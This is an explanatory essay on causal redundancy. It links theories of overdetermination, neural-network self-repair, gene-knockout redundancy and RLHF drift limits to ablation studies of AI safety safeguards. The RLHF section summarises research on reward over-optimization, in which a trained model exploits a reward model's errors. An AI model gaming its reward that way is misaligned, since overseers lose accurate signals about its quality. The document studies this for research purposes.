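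Counterfactual theories handle overdetermination and preemption by holding certain facts fixed, but Andreas and Guenther (2022) object that this strategy gives the wrong result for switches. In a standard example, an engineer sends a train down one of two tracks that later rejoin. The train would arrive either way, so the engineer does not seem to have caused its arrival. But if we hold fixed the fact that the train did not use the other track, its arrival depends on the switch. The choice between DPO and reinforcement learning might be a switch of this kind if both would have produced an equally safe model. Halpern responds by discounting abnormal possibilities, such as a train that does not follow the track the engineer set for it.

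Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, set out twelve definitions of actual causation, one of which turned out to be equivalent to Halpern's latest, and the field has not settled on a single definition. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) therefore defines overdetermination relative to a theory. It occurs when something is a cause under that theory but fails the but-for test. An ablation that finds no effect is therefore not enough to show overdetermination, because the team also needs some other reason to think the ingredient was a cause.

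Even testing every combination of ingredients would not always show which ones caused the success. Walkingshaw and Erwig (2011), in *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation*, modelled a private who charges when either a general or a major orders it. In one model, both orders act on the private directly, while in the other, the general's order cancels the major's. The private behaves identically in both models for all four combinations of orders. But when both officers give the order, either order counts as a cause in the first model, and only the general's does in the second. Eight training runs would cover every combination of the three safeguards, but the team still could not tell from the success rates whether the refusal examples had preempted the reward stage. It would also have to look at what each stage changed.

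### Dividing responsibility among the safeguards

The definitions so far give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a degree of responsibility,

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility zero. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any one of the remaining votes became decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 victory, every winning vote is decisive and each voter has responsibility 1.

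If any one of the three safeguards would stop a request, two must be removed before the outcome depends on the third. So k is 2, and each safeguard has responsibility 1/3.

The same method works for the other requests. Suppose that each safeguard either would or would not stop a given request, and that each independently stops 90% of them. Out of 1,000 requests, we should expect:

| Safeguards that would stop the request alone | Requests | Responsibility of each one |
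|---|---|---|
| Three | 729 | 1/3 |
| Two | 243 | 1/2 |
| One | 27 | 1 |
| None | 1 | |

Of the requests that the assistant refuses, 27 depend on a single safeguard, nine on each. Removing one safeguard changes the outcome only for its nine requests, so its leave-one-out effect is 0.9 percentage points. Under the but-for test, no safeguard is a cause of the other 972 refusals.

Averaged over all 1,000 requests, each safeguard has a responsibility of 0.333, which matches its Shapley value of 33.3 points. The two measures agree here because each safeguard is enough on its own for every refusal it can produce. They differ when causes need each other. Halpern considers a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and a dropped match. Each has responsibility 1/2 if either was enough and 1 if the fire needed both, whereas its Shapley value would be 1/2 in both cases. Degrees of responsibility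 can therefore distinguish causes that overlap from causes that need each other, but they are not shares of a total, since the eleven voters' responsibilities add up to almost 2.

Chockler and Halpern's formula is a convention, and Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition". He mentions an alternative, 1/2^k, that would give each safeguard 1/4 instead of 1/3. He also cites psychological evidence that people assign responsibility roughly as the original formula does, though they seem to consider the number of routes that would make a cause decisive as well as the length of the shortest one.

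### Describing the effect more finely

Some philosophers doubt that overdetermination occurs. Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that the supposed examples are actually cases of preemption or joint causation. Two rocks that hit a bottle together break it into different pieces than one rock would. If the effect is this exact shattering, it would not have happened without Suzy's throw, so her throw passes the but-for test.

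Lewis considered a similar solution to late preemption, which treats the slightly later shattering that would have occurred without Suzy as a different event. He rejected it because it counts too many things as causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner changes when the death occurs and would therefore count as a cause of the death.

The right level of detail depends on what we want to explain. Halpern shows that adding variables for whether lightning alone, a match alone or both started a fire can turn a part of a cause into a full cause under his 2015 definition. He thinks this is reasonable, because someone who includes those variables presumably cares how the fire started. A developer who asks why an assistant did not help someone build a bomb cares that it refused rather than how it worded the refusal, and at that level of detail the refusal is still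 overdetermined.

Bunzl's argument does have a practical use. A team can record the probability that the assistant will comply with each request, not only whether it complied. If every safeguard cuts that probability tenfold, removing one raises it tenfold, even when the assistant still refuses. This won't help if one safeguard alone drives the probability as low as all three do.

### From single events to training recipes

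All these theories concern single events. Lewis explicitly excluded causal generalizations, and Halpern distinguishes "smoking causes lung cancer" from the claim that one man's smoking caused his cancer. Claims about training can be of either kind. "Refusal examples make assistants safer" is a generalization, whereas "the refusal examples helped to make this assistant safe" is about one training run.

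A failure rate is calculated from individual events, so the theories can be applied to one request at a time, as in the table. That requires knowing which safeguards would have stopped each request. A team could estimate this by training models with one safeguard each and testing them on the same requests. But those would be different models, and a new random seed can change individual answers, so the averages would be more reliable than conclusions about any particular refusal.

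Chance complicates this further, because an assistant may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis handled chance by asking whether the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. If removing one safeguard lowers the chance of a refusal only from 99.9% to 99%, a refusal is not much less likely without it, so the probabilistic version also misses redundant causes.

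The theories are therefore most useful to developers for identifying what an experiment holds fixed. A leave-one-out test keeps the other ingredients but lets their effects change. Halpern's test can also keep some of those effects as they were, while the test with imagined values removes the backups. A team that reports only "we removed X and nothing happened" has run the leave-one-out test, and its result doesn't determine what the other two would show.

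### Mueller on neural networks

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, brought this literature to interpretability research, which tries to explain what the parts of a neural network do. Researchers in this field often disable one part at a time and keep only those whose removal changes the output. Mueller argued that this method systematically misses redundant parts. For example, if two neurons can each push a third almost to its maximum, disabling either one has little effect because the other keeps the third near its maximum. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also argues that unchanged behaviour after an intervention does not show that the disabled part had no role.

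Every part of a network may have at least a small measurable effect, since networks deal in quantities. But Mueller argued that researchers usually discard parts whose effects fall below a threshold, which turns the quantities back into yes-or-no answers. These omissions will not be random if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

He also conceded that when several causes in a network produce the same effect, their contributions are often additive, so each is detectable by itself. At the time, he knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several parts were active together and any one of them would have been enough. Even so, a detectable effect can be misleading. A large enough test would detect the leave-one-out effect of each of the three safeguards, but that effect is a hundredth of what the safeguard achieves alone.

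*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of some small groups of neurons and found that more than one subset can be sufficient for a behaviour. It also found that two common ways of disabling neurons, setting their output to zero and replacing it with their output on another input, gave completely different results for the same neurons. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructed cases in which two or more components carry the same signal. In these cases, replacing any one component's activity with its activity on another input flips the network's decision, but deleting any one component changes nothing.

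Whether an ablation finds a preempting cause depends on how much of its effect the backup replaces. Suppose a component adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, and a backup takes over when a researcher disables that component. If the backup supplies 6 points, the score falls by 4 and the researcher finds the main component. If it supplies all 10, the score does not change, and the ablation misses both. Mueller's claim that simple ablations would find the preempting cause and miss only the backup therefore needs correcting. The backup in his own example is complete, since Billy's rock breaks the bottle when Suzy doesn't throw.

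### Self-repair in trained language models

Researchers have measured this in language models and call it self-repair. Wang and colleagues first described it in 2022, in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A few attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, moved the right name to the end. When the researchers disabled these heads, others that had contributed little began to do the same job.

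*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) later measured how poorly single ablations detect such backups. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, including three main name-moving heads and eight documented backups. The study ranked the other 141 heads first by the effect of disabling each one in the intact model, and then by how much each one's importance grew once the three main heads were disabled. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup 60% of the time in the first ranking and 94% of the time in the second, compared with 50% expected by chance.

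McGrath and colleagues named the same pattern in whole layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. In fact-recall tests, they disabled a layer by replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts. They expected this to do at least as much damage as losing the layer's direct contribution, because later layers would also lose an input. On most prompts and in most layers, it did less damage. In their examples, a later attention layer partly took over, and some later layers that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less.

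McGrath and colleagues' model developed backups even though it was trained without dropout, a method that disables random parts of a network during training and so might encourage it to develop them. Nothing else in the model's training was designed to prepare it for missing parts either.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested how complete the repair is. They disabled individual heads in several models, including the open model Pythia-1B, which they ran on a million tokens of its training text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the score of the right next token with how much that score falls when the head is disabled. If a head adds 0.5 and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

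Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was usually incomplete, so disabling them still caused a small drop. The amount of repair also varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. On average, Mueller's claim holds for many heads because their backups are partial. Ablation can detect such a head but will underestimate its contribution.

Part of the repair comes from normalization rather than backup. Before a language model produces its final scores, a normalization step rescales its internal signal to a standard size. Disabling a head tends to shrink the signal, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this might account for about 30% of the repair. In a smaller model, they looked at the tokens where one head contributed most. The rescaling amplified the remaining signal on 91% of those tokens when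 they replaced the head's output with output from unrelated text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the repair into components. The study disabled ten heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and measured a repair of 0.97 logits (the units of the model's raw scores). Other parts of the network supplied 0.51 of this by changing their own contributions. The rest came from normalization and from heads that normally suppress copied words but now did so less. The study also found repair in another model after storing the weights of selected heads at very low precision, so networks can partly compensate for damage other than deletion. That test used a deliberately poor compression method, and the amount of repair may differ in practice.

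It is still unclear how much of this is preemption. On the name-completion task, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* identified seven heads that fit its account, in which heads already oppose the right answer in the intact model and their opposition shrinks along with the signal. This account does not require an idle backup to take over. Other heads may still be true backups, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* indicates. Since either mechanism can produce a smaller drop than expected, researchers cannot tell from the size of the drop which one was responsible.

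## What gene knockouts reveal about hidden functions

Geneticists were running leave-one-out experiments long before anyone trained a chat assistant. In a gene knockout, researchers delete or disable one gene in a cell or animal and compare the result with a normal one, usually measuring success by growth or survival. Thousands of knockouts have seemed to do nothing, and redundancy is only one of the explanations geneticists have given.

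### Deleting yeast genes one at a time

When biologists sequenced the genome of baker's yeast in the 1990s, most of the protein-coding genes they found were new. In 1998, a group of laboratories set out to learn what the genes did by deleting each one, as Giaever and Nislow (2014) describe in *The Yeast Deletion Collection*. Yeast cells can carry two copies of every gene, so the laboratories first deleted one copy, which let the cell survive even if the gene was vital. They then had each strain produce spores, as *A comprehensive overview of yeast libraries* explains. A spore has only one copy of each gene, so if the spores without a gene could not grow, that gene was essential.

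The project finished in 2002. Giaever, Chu and colleagues reported in *Functional Profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae Genome* that 1,105 of the 5,916 genes they deleted, or 18.7%, were essential for growth in a rich glucose medium. Yeast could live without any one of the other 4,811. *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* (1999), which covered the first third of the collection, had put the essential share at 17%.

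Part of the explanation is that survival is a coarse measure. About 15% of the surviving strains grew slowly in the rich medium, some at only 12% of the normal rate. A team that recorded only survival would have missed these effects. But most of the surviving strains grew at a normal rate.

The collection also left out some of the genes most likely to have backups. When two genes had nearly identical sequences, the laboratories could not design a deletion that would remove only one of them. The genes for yeast's main sodium pumps are missing for this reason, even though Giaever and colleagues were looking for genes that help yeast survive in salt.

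### Paralogs and synthetic lethality

Cells occasionally duplicate a stretch of DNA by mistake, and their descendants inherit two copies of the genes in it. Genes that descend from one duplicated gene are called paralogs. They may evolve different functions, or one may stop working, but many still overlap in function. About 70% of human protein-coding genes have at least one paralog (Xin and Zhang, 2023, *Paralog-based synthetic lethality*).

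If a paralog can take over when a gene is lost, genes with paralogs should be essential less often. *Paralog buffering contributes to the variable essentiality of genes* (De Kegel and Ryan, 2019) reports this pattern in yeast, where an early analysis found genes without a paralog more than twice as likely to be essential. But a comparison of averages doesn't show that any particular pair overlaps in function, so researchers have to delete both genes to test that.

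Two genes are synthetic lethal if a cell can survive the loss of either one but dies if it loses both. In yeast, about 25–35% of paralog pairs are synthetic lethal, compared with fewer than 5% of randomly chosen pairs. Having a paralog is therefore a useful but unreliable clue that a gene has a backup.

In human cells, the genes CNOT7 and CNOT8 make interchangeable parts of a protein complex that regulates gene activity. The complex needs only one of them, so cells can cope with losing either gene but grow very poorly if they lose both. ASF1A and ASF1B make proteins that handle histones, which DNA wraps around. Xin and Zhang list this pair among those that researchers have confirmed in small, targeted experiments. In HAP1, a human cell line with only one copy of most genes, cells without ASF1A depend on ASF1B.

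Genes can be synthetic lethal without being paralogs. Cancer drugs that block PARP, an enzyme involved in DNA repair, kill tumour cells that have lost the repair genes BRCA1 or BRCA2, while cells with working BRCA genes survive. Losing one gene makes the tumour dependent on another it could previously do without. Similarly, when a developer drops one of two overlapping safeguards, the assistant becomes dependent on the other.

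### Cdk2 and Cdk4 in mice

The enzymes Cdk2 and Cdk4 help start cell division, partly by inactivating RB, a protein that holds division back. According to *Frontiers in Cell-Cycle-Targeting Therapies*, Cdk4 and its close relative Cdk6 begin the inactivation and Cdk2 completes it. Mice can live without Cdk2 or without Cdk4, but the two enzymes' functions overlap only partly. *Cyclin-dependent protein kinases and cell cycle regulation in biology and disease* reports that mice of both sexes are sterile without Cdk2, so Cdk4 evidently can't replace it in making eggs and sperm.

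Mice that lack both Cdk2 and Cdk4 from conception die, but studies disagree about when. Berthet and Kaldis (2006), in *Cdk2 and Cdk4 cooperatively control the expression of Cdc2*, describe embryos that die in the womb, with the heart especially affected. In *Mice thrive without Cdk4 and Cdk2* (2007), the mice completed embryonic development and died soon after birth, presumably of heart failure. *The Role of CDKs and CDKIs in Murine Development*, a later review, describes the relationship between the two enzymes as unclear.

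The 2007 experiments also removed Cdk2 from adult mice that had never had Cdk4. These mice showed no obvious abnormalities. They also recovered normally after surgeons removed part of their livers, and that recovery requires many cells to divide. Early embryos also grow without either enzyme. So most cells can divide without the pair, and losing both is fatal only because of what happens at a particular stage of development.

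The result also depends on which genes researchers remove together. Mice without Cdk2 and Cdk6 are viable, but mice that also lack Cdk4 begin to die in the womb about two weeks after conception. A team that removed only Cdk2 and Cdk6 might have concluded that this family of enzymes had little to do with survival.

### Testing two genes at once

Researchers often disable genes in human cells with CRISPR, in which a short guide RNA leads an enzyme to cut a chosen gene and the cell's imperfect repair leaves the gene broken. Dede, McLaughlin and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplex enCas12a screens detect functional buffering among paralogs*, started from single-gene CRISPR screens of hundreds of cancer cell lines. Of 7,282 genes active in nearly all the lines, 42% were not essential in any. These genes were more than twice as likely as commonly essential ones to have a fairly similar paralog (27.9%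 against 11.6%).

To find out whether paralogs were hiding each other's effects, the team chose 405 pairs and disabled both genes in each. They used enCas12a, a cutting enzyme that can take two guides from a single strand of RNA. Each gene had three guides, and the team tested all nine combinations per pair in both orders, for a total of 18 constructs. To measure each gene alone, they paired its guides with guides for genes that cells don't need. Cells in both the single and double tests therefore had their DNA cut in two places, and the only difference was whether the second cut hit the paralog or an unneeded gene.

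The team put the constructs into lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer cells and let the cells double ten times. A construct that disables something the cells need becomes rarer because the cells that carry it die or divide slowly. The team measured this as a log fold change, the logarithm of the ratio of the construct's final to starting abundance.

A double knockout can do more damage than either single knockout even if the genes have nothing to do with each other. The team therefore needed to know what to expect from two unrelated losses, and they calculated it by adding the logarithms:

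expected change without A and B = change without A + change without B

interaction = observed change without A and B − expected change

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying proportions. Suppose that constructs against gene A end at 80% of their starting abundance and constructs against gene B at 90%. If the genes act independently, constructs against both should end at 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If the constructs against both end at 5% instead, the cells needed at least one of the two genes. In base-2 logarithms, the expected change is −0.47, the observed change is −4.32 and the interaction is −3.85.

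Esmaeili Anvar, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this rule in *Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening*. They built strings of seven guides, each targeting either an essential gene or one that cells don't need, and tried all 128 combinations. For strings that targeted two essential genes, the sum of the separate effects explained 78% to 91% of the variation in the results. So the rule seems to be a good baseline for genes that aren't backups for each other.

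The company with three safeguards could have used the same calculation to detect their redundancy. Removing one safeguard lowers success from 99.9% to 99%, so the assistant keeps 99.1% of its successes. If each removal had the same proportional effect, removing all three would leave a success rate of 97.2%, but the actual rate is zero. The calculation reveals this interaction only if the company multiplies success rates, as geneticists do with survival. On a scale of failure ratios, the safeguards don't interact. Success rates are the better choice here because the company wants to know how much safety it will lose.

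### What the double knockouts found

Most of the double knockouts did about as much damage as expected. But Dede and colleagues found that 24 of the 405 pairs did far more damage in at least one cell line, and 14 of those did so in all three. CNOT7 and CNOT8 were one such pair. Single knockouts had not revealed the importance of these pairs because each gene's partner was still there.

The 24 pairs are only 6% of those tested, well below the share of synthetic lethal pairs in yeast. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the team used a strict threshold and the method doesn't disable both genes in every cell (it did so in about 80% of cells in a preliminary test with two other genes). Some pairs also belonged to complexes that these cells didn't need. For example, earlier work had found that ARID1A and ARID1B are synthetic lethal, but losing both did no unusual damage here, probably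 because the three cell lines could do without the whole complex. A double knockout with no effect therefore doesn't rule out redundancy either.

Other laboratories have run similar screens, with limited agreement. Esmaeili Anvar and colleagues re-analysed five studies by a single method and found 388 synthetic lethal pairs, only 26 of which appeared in more than one study. Some of the disagreement arises because the studies mostly tested different pairs, but they also varied in how consistent their results were across cell lines. Masked effects are well established, but many of the individual pairs still need confirmation.

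Drugs provide separate evidence that single knockouts miss important functions. MEK and ERK are two families of signalling proteins that many cancer cells need for growth. Single-gene screens missed their importance because each family has more than one member. A drug can reveal it by blocking the related proteins together.

Removing two genes may not be enough if more than two back each other up. About two-thirds of human genes with a paralog have several, and De Kegel and Ryan found that genes with more paralogs were less likely to be essential. Esmaeili Anvar and colleagues therefore designed a set of about 49,000 constructs that can disable up to four genes at once. It covers 4,435 pairs of paralogs, 376 groups of three and 100 groups of four. The company would likewise have to remove all three safeguards to see how much the assistant relied on them.

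### Backups that respond to the loss

When a paralog lets a cell survive a knockout, the paralog may already have been performing enough of the deleted gene's function (standing redundancy), or the cell may make more of the paralog's protein after the loss (compensation). A double knockout can't distinguish the two because it kills the cell in both cases.

In *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss*, Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues (2025) looked for compensation by measuring proteins. They obtained HAP1 cells that each lacked one of 34 genes and confirmed that the matching protein had fallen in 23 cases. This let them check 46 pairs of paralogs. In 14 pairs, the cells made more of the remaining protein after losing its partner. For instance, cells without DDX17 made more DDX5, and vice versa.

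In three pairs, the remaining protein became scarcer, which Venkatesh and colleagues call collateral loss. It can happen when two proteins stabilize each other by binding together, so losing one makes the other break down. A knockout then exaggerates what the missing gene does by itself, because it also reduces the amount of the partner protein.

The team had chosen genes that seemed likely to show compensation, so 14 out of 46 is not a typical rate. They also analysed 930 tumours, many of which had lost one copy of some genes. They ran 5,128 tests of how losing a gene was related to the level of its paralog's protein, and 12% showed compensation while 10% showed collateral loss. These are correlations, and most of the losses left a second copy of the gene in place, but they suggest that losing a gene can lower the level of its paralog's protein almost as often as it raises it.

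Compensation was more common among synthetic lethal pairs, as expected if the extra protein helps the cell survive. But an increase doesn't prove that the cell needs the protein. In Giaever and colleagues' yeast experiments, fewer than 7% of the genes that became significantly more active in a medium containing the sugar galactose were also needed for normal growth there. Some of the others may have had backups, and some may have become more active without doing anything useful.

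Cells can also compensate by evolving. Yeast strains that grow poorly after a deletion sometimes acquire a second mutation that repairs the damage, and its carriers outgrow the rest. A laboratory that tests the strain later may see a healthy culture and conclude that the missing gene was unimportant. Giaever and Nislow recommend using a population of cells for each deletion instead of the descendants of a single cell, which might all carry the same repair. The problem seems modest in practice. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (Turco, Chang and colleagues, 2023) estimated that such mutations raise the relative risk of linking a gene to the wrong function by no more than 3%.

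### Functions that the test does not require

A knockout may also have no effect because the cell doesn't need the gene's function under the test conditions, whether or not the gene has a backup. Yeast cells that can't make the amino acid tryptophan will grow only if their food contains enough of it. Another yeast gene, GPD1, helps cells make glycerol when their surroundings become very salty or sugary. Cells without GPD1 survive in ordinary medium but grow less well in concentrated salt or sorbitol. The closely related gene GPD2 doesn't make up for the loss in sorbitol, so a similar gene isn't always a working backup.

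To see how common such hidden functions are, Turco and colleagues collected 14,495 published screens of the yeast deletion strains, covering more than 7,500 environments. They scored each strain by how many standard deviations it lay from the most typical strain in the same screen. Virtually every gene had at least one score beyond 3, which they took as evidence that no gene is truly dispensable. But such scores were rare, occurring in no more than 0.6% of the screens for half of the genes.

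With so many screens, some of these scores must be due to chance. If random noise followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% of scores would lie beyond 3, and a tenth of the genes had rates below 0.3%. For those genes, one extreme score is weak evidence of a function. The evidence is much stronger for the genes involved in making tryptophan. Deleting them produced similar patterns of sensitivity to more than a thousand chemicals, some of which were already known to interfere with tryptophan in other organisms.

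Circumstances also matter in human cells. De Kegel and Ryan looked at genes with paralogs that were essential in some cancer cell lines but not in others. They could attribute this variation to backup by a paralog in only 13–17% of cases. Their method can detect a backup only if its activity varies between cell lines, so the true share may be higher. Still, even when a gene has a paralog, it isn't safe to assume that redundancy explains why a knockout has no effect.

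### Genes that may do nothing

It is also possible that the gene does nothing relevant. Biologists take this possibility seriously for long non-coding RNAs, which cells copy from DNA but do not use to make proteins. Some researchers think most of these RNAs are accidental by-products. *Reverse-genetics studies of lncRNAs* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2020) lists many knockouts of such RNAs in mice, several of which produced no visible defect.

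Malat1 is one of the best-studied examples. Researchers disabled it in mice in three different ways, and each time the healthy animals showed no apparent abnormality. Effects appeared when later experiments put the mice under strain. Mice without Malat1 suffered more brain damage when their blood supply was interrupted. In mice prone to breast cancer, one knockout increased the spread of tumours to the lungs, whereas another made tumour cells less able to migrate. So Malat1 probably does something, but its role in cancer is unclear because the results conflict.

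Biologists use rescue tests to settle such disputes. They put the missing RNA back, usually from another place in the genome, and check whether the defect disappears. In the experiment where deleting Malat1 led to more lung tumours, restoring it reversed the effect, which makes it less likely that the deletion had damaged something else. Most of the mouse studies that Gao and colleagues list did not include this test.

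Without a rescue test, researchers can blame the wrong gene. Mice developed heart defects and died around birth when researchers deleted the whole stretch of DNA that encodes one long non-coding RNA near the heart gene Hand2, but their hearts looked normal when only the start of the RNA's gene was deleted. The heart needed something in the DNA itself, not the RNA. Single-gene CRISPR screens can mislead in a similar way, because a guide may also match the gene's paralog and cut both, making a supposed single knockout a double one. De Kegel and Ryan discarded such guides before comparing genes with and without paralogs.

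A rescue test can only explain a defect that has already appeared. If a knockout has no effect, biologists have to look for a defect by removing likely backups, changing the environment or using animals with a disease. Removing a backup reveals a defect in fruit flies, where males that lack both the roX1 and roX2 RNAs are less likely to survive. Restoring the RNA rescues them.

If none of these tests finds a defect, the gene is more likely to do nothing, but researchers can always propose another backup or another environment. Evolution provides further evidence, because natural selection doesn't protect a gene that does nothing, so random mutations should gradually destroy it. Giaever and colleagues found that 67% of the yeast genes that weren't essential in rich medium encoded proteins similar to one in another organism, compared with 82% of essential genes. Such widespread similarity would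 be hard to explain if most of the non-essential genes were useless.

### How far the comparison with training recipes goes

Deleting a gene from conception is like retraining a model without an ingredient, because everything that comes later can adjust to the gap. Deleting a gene in an adult is more like disabling part of a finished model. One experiment can't replace the other because their results can differ. Mice without Cdk4 need Cdk2 to survive past birth, but they can safely lose Cdk2 as adults. A model might likewise need refusal examples early in training but keep refusing if the developer left them out of later updates.

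Compensation also has a close counterpart in training. When a developer removes the refusal examples and the reward stage then corrects more harmful answers, the reward stage is acting like a paralog whose protein becomes more abundant after the other gene is knocked out. Self-repair in a trained network is a looser match because the weights can't change.

Training ingredients can also have functions that a test doesn't measure. Suppose a developer adds refusal examples in Welsh and then tests the model only in English. Removing the examples may not change the score, even if no other ingredient does the same job. A few requests in Welsh would show what the examples do, but the developer could remove every other safety measure in search of a backup and still not find out.

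The comparison is weaker when it comes to evolution. Natural selection gives biologists some reason to think a gene that has survived for millions of years does something useful. A training ingredient may survive from one recipe to the next because nobody has had time to test it, or because the team copied it from an earlier model, so its long history is much weaker evidence that it works.

Biologists can also test far more combinations. A single flask can hold cells with thousands of different knockouts, which researchers count by sequencing their DNA. In yeast, *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* covers about 23 million double mutants, of which roughly 550,000 did worse than expected. Nobody can pool training runs this way. A recipe with ten ingredients has only 45 pairs. But if each pair required a new pretraining run like those of Tice and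 colleagues, testing them all would take about 900,000 hours of processor time.

Human cells have nearly 190 million possible pairs of protein-coding genes, too many for biologists to test them all. *A next-generation dual guide CRISPR system for genetic interaction library screening* (Burgold, Karakoc et al., 2025) tested just over 100,000 pairs of guides, less than a thousandth as many. Researchers therefore have to choose which pairs to test. Comparing DNA sequences helps them choose, because it can identify paralogs, which are genes that share an ancestor, before any experiment. Genes that back each other up without sharing an ancestor, as BRCA1 and PARP do, are much harder to find this way.

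Training ingredients have no ancestry of this kind. Two safety datasets drawn from the same source are an obvious pair to test together, but most ingredients have less in common. A filter on the pretraining text, a KL penalty and a system prompt are different kinds of things, introduced at different times. If two of them prevented the same failure, a developer could not tell from their form that both should be removed at once.

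## The KL penalty and other limits on how far a model drifts

A KL penalty and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) both keep a model close to its starting point. Few developers would think to remove them together, because the penalty is a term in the training objective, while LoRA saves memory by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with both, with each alone and with neither, and only the run with neither collapsed.

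Developers have often removed the KL penalty alone and seen no harm. The penalty may be useless, or something else in the recipe may already have been limiting the drift.

### What the penalty guards against

With the penalty, RLHF maximizes the reward model's score, r, minus β times the KL divergence of the model in training, π, from the reference model, π_ref. This divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses y that π writes to prompts x. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and large when π often writes responses that π_ref almost never would.

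A reward model is most likely to be wrong about unusual responses, because it learned from more ordinary ones. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. A model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit such errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

The penalized objective has an exact solution:

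π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it one point above everything else. The ideal solution writes the nonsense about 2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05. The penalty's protection therefore depends heavily on β and on the size of the reward model's errors, although a real training run may stop long before it reaches the ideal solution.

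According to Lambert, early RLHF developers set a target for drift and used a controller to adjust β during training. The controller raised β when the model drifted more than the target and lowered it when the model drifted less, by up to 2% per update. If a developer loosened another limit on drift, the controller would raise β to compensate, so ablating that limit would show less than its full effect. Later recipes that keep the penalty mostly use a small fixed β.

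### Over-optimization with a known right answer

Researchers need to know the true quality of each response to see when optimization starts to do harm, but human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, and then trained language models to maximize a proxy's score. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called reward over-optimization.

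If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). By the same formula, the whole improvement is gone once the model has drifted e, or about 2.7, times as far as the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which moves the peak further out, so a better reward model lets training go further before it does harm.

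Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had drifted. A stronger penalty made the model settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so they compared its effect to early stopping. For a given amount of drift, the penalized model had a higher proxy score but no measurable advantage in gold score. They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

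If they are right, the same ablation can give different results depending on how a team chooses its final model. Removing the penalty doesn't hurt a team that saves checkpoints and keeps the one with the best gold score, because the unpenalized run passes through the same peak. But a team that trains for a fixed number of steps may go past the peak without the penalty and end up with a lower gold score. Choosing a checkpoint is therefore an ingredient too, though ablation tables seldom list it. It requires a quality measure other than the proxy, since the proxy score keeps rising after the peak.

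### Other ingredients that limit drift

Several common ingredients restrain a model, often as a side effect of something else:

- LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices, BA. The rank r is the number of columns in B. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million, so training can change the matrix only in a few directions.
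- Early stopping ends training, or picks a checkpoint, before the model has moved far.
- Clipped updates limit each step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF, compares the probability of each response with its probability under a recent version of the model. Once the ratio moves outside a narrow range, a further change in the same direction earns nothing. A low learning rate also makes the steps smaller.
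- Training on the model's own samples can reinforce only responses that the model already produces.

Clipping limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can drift in total, because it compares the model with a recent version that is itself updated during training. Gao and colleagues still found that clipping greatly slowed drift from the initial model. It also seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

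A better reward model can also reduce drift. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models to withstand adversarial attacks, and the language models trained with them tended to drift less per token. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. In its experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty. Lambert's *Regularization* describes how InstructGPT kept some ordinary pretraining text in its reinforcement learning stage to preserve older skills. A recipe may contain several of these ingredients, and an ablation of the KL penalty usually leaves the others in place.

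### Removing the penalty from LoRA training

In 2023, researchers generally regarded the KL penalty as essential to RLHF. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) tested this view on LLaMA 7B, an early open model, in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*. They used PPO with a reward model learned from human preferences, and rank-8 LoRA, which trained about 0.2% of the weights. Language models then judged the responses to 805 instructions against those of an older OpenAI model.

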